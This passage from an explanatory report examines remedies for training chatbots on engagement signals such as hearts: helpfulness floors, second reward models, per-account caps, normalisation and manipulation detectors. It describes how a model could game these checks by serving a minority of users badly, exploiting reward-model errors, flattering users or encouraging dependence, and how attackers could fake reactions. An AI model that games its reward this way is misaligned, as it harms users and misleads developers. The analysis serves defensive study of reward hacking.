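where *μ* rises whenever helpfulness is below the floor and falls when it is above. The developer fixes the result it will accept, and training finds the weight. With a floor of 1.50 on Meta's helpfulness scale, for example, neither version trained on hearts would have passed, at 1.46 and 1.28. Han and colleagues compared only fixed weights, so their experiment can't show how much engagement a model could gain while staying above such a floor.

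Nie and colleagues monitored general abilities while training Meta's AI characters for engagement. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model they used as a baseline. On a set of programming problems, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the baseline. A floor requiring every score to stay within 5% of the baseline would have rejected this version on three of eight tests. To set such floors, a developer has to decide whether a character on Instagram needs to solve hard mathematics problems.

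A model can keep its average helpfulness above a floor while serving some users badly. If the average is 1.53 and the floor is 1.50, the model can make its answers 1.5 points worse for 2% of users and still meet the floor. Williams and colleagues' model targeted a minority of that size. Separate floors for different groups of users would help only if the developer knew which groups to check. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, so training a model to stay above the floor can reward it for exploiting errors in the score.

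An independent reward model can catch some of these errors. Since the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues have treated disagreement between their two reward models, which had learned from different conversations, as a warning. Two reward models that learn from the same data will probably make many of the same mistakes. Nie and colleagues also compare a design that scores answers separately with one that sees both answers together, but both designs start from the same language model and learn from the same preferences.

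The check also needs reliable data. Nie and colleagues tested one reward model before and after further training. Measured against single annotators' choices, its accuracy was 59.0% both times. On pairs where three annotators all agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Noise in the first test had hidden the improvement, and it could also hide a decline. Getting three opinions on each pair costs three times as much, but a developer needs far fewer pairs for checking than for training.

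An independent reward model also becomes less useful as a check the more it is used. If a team trains 50 versions and releases the one that scores best on the check, it has selected partly for the check's errors, as in best-of-n sampling. Exploiting two reward models is harder than exploiting one, but a feature that appeals to both groups of annotators, such as a confident tone, will score well on both.

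Developers can also look for particular tricks and remove them. Nie and colleagues found characters overusing phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and removed them from the training data and prompts, which cut repetitive phrases by 60% in live conversations. They also discarded pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to judge by those features. This works well for tricks that someone has noticed, but a model that stops using one catchphrase may start overusing another.

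### Making false reactions expensive

Developers can cap how many reactions count from each account. If only one heart counted per account, the 1,000 false hearts in the earlier example would require 1,000 accounts. Passing the text-message checks for those accounts would cost about $260 in the United States and nearly $5,000 in Japan, so a cap works best where accounts are expensive. A cap also stops a few enthusiasts from dominating the reward, but it discards much of the heaviest users' feedback.

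Whether a cap prevents manipulation depends on what it limits. Nie and colleagues limited each AI character to 3% of the conversations they selected, so that popular characters would not crowd out the rest. This does not limit the influence of one person who rates many characters.

Normalisation compares a reaction with what is usual for that user. If a developer subtracts each user's average, an account that leaves a heart on every answer contributes nothing, because each heart is worth 1 − 1 = 0. An attacker can get around this by leaving hearts on only a tenth of answers, all about the product being promoted, so that each heart is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

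Krishnan and Evans's adjustment for each author's usual engagement can also be exploited, because an author with no history gets a baseline of zero. A new account that bought enough engagement for a score of 150 would keep all 150 points. Giving new accounts the average baseline for all authors would prevent this, though an attacker could still lower an account's baseline by publishing a few dull posts first.

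Some platforms give more credit to posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those with a uniform one. To exploit this rule, an attacker would need accounts with convincing histories on both sides. A model could exploit it more easily, because people of every political view seem to like friendly farewells.

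### Detecting coordinated campaigns

Market surveillance faces a similar problem, since promoters also use fake accounts. Neela (2025), in *AIMM*, proposed a daily score for the risk that a social-media campaign is manipulating a stock:

risk = 0.25 × number of posts + 0.15 × positive sentiment + 0.20 × bot activity + 0.20 × coordination + 0.20 × unusual trading

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. Coordination starts from the share of pairs of posts that are nearly identical in wording. A sample of 200 posts contains 19,900 pairs. If 50 of the posts are near copies of one another, they make up 1,225 of those pairs, or about 6%. A campaign that writes a quarter of all posts can therefore produce a small raw figure, which AIMM then rescales against the stock's own history.

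AIMM uses real prices and trading volumes but artificial social-media data. Reddit's posts from 2021 were no longer available through the usual channels, so Neela generated data to match published descriptions of the meme-stock episodes. The tests can therefore show that the software runs, but not that it would recognise a real campaign.

Even on this data, the results were weak. The test covered 33 stock-days, three of which Neela labelled as manipulation. AIMM raised no alerts at its default threshold. A lower threshold caught all three without a false alarm, but Neela had chosen the weights with the GameStop episode in mind, and three cases are too few to judge by. On GameStop, a simple rule using only prices and trading volume ranked the labelled days above normal ones 86% of the time, compared with 65% for AIMM.

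Neela argues that AIMM's advantage is early warning and reports that it flagged GameStop 22 days before the peak. That claim depends on scores above 0.55, but elsewhere in the paper the highest score that month is 0.45.

In *AIMM-X*, Neela (2026) tested a successor on 24 stocks and funds. The system adds up how unusual a stock's return, volatility and public attention are each day, and it flagged 233 periods in 2024. The attention data were again artificial, and price shocks dominated the ranking. After Neela removed the most extreme values, the 15 highest-ranked periods all began on January 10, two days after the data started, when the system had almost no history to define what was normal. Neela calls the output evidence for people to investigate, not proof of wrongdoing, but a reviewer starting from the top of the ranking would have spent the first hours on what are probably statistical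 accidents.

AIMM-X also has a component meant to detect gaming of a single platform, but it was inactive in the test. It would lower a period's rank when attention rose on one source and not on others. This seems backwards for finding manipulation, because interest in a stock usually rises on several platforms together, so a rise on only one is more suspicious. The same calculation would suit an engagement reward better, since a developer could use it to give less credit to an answer that got many hearts in the developer's app but did no better in random surveys.

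Neela acknowledges that manipulators could paraphrase their messages, spread them over more accounts or wait for real news, but did not test any of these tactics. People faking chatbot ratings would not even need to paraphrase, because a heart contains no wording to compare.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Main cost | Can a model satisfy it without improving? | Can an attacker get around it? |
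|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | Very noisy estimates | Yes, with features that prompt more reactions than expected | Yes, and rare reactions count for more |
| Random surveys | Few answers, which are hard to predict | Yes, if people say they want flattery | Only with a large share of all users |
| Retention | Long delays | Yes, by encouraging dependence | Yes, by keeping accounts active |
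| Lower engagement weight | Smaller gains | Yes, but more slowly | Yes, with more false reactions |
| Helpfulness floor | Some engagement | Yes, by failing a minority or exploiting the score | Not with hearts alone, if paid raters supply the score |
| Independent reward model | A second set of data | Yes, if both models share an error | Only by reaching both sets of data |
| Caps per account | Less information from heavy users | Yes, since sincere reactions still count | Yes, with more accounts |
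| Normalisation | Poor baselines for new accounts | Yes, if a trick works on most users | Yes, by building a history |
| Anomaly detection | False alarms and staff time | Yes, since sincere reactions look normal | Yes, by acting like ordinary users |

Remedies against false feedback do little to stop a model from exploiting engagement rewards. Combining surveys of randomly chosen users with a minimum helpfulness score from paid raters is stronger, because attackers can't volunteer for either group and the raters don't have to share the users' tastes. Both checks can still miss an answer that users and raters like but that harms the user later. Only delayed outcomes could reveal that harm, and return visits measure it poorly because people also return to things that are bad for them.
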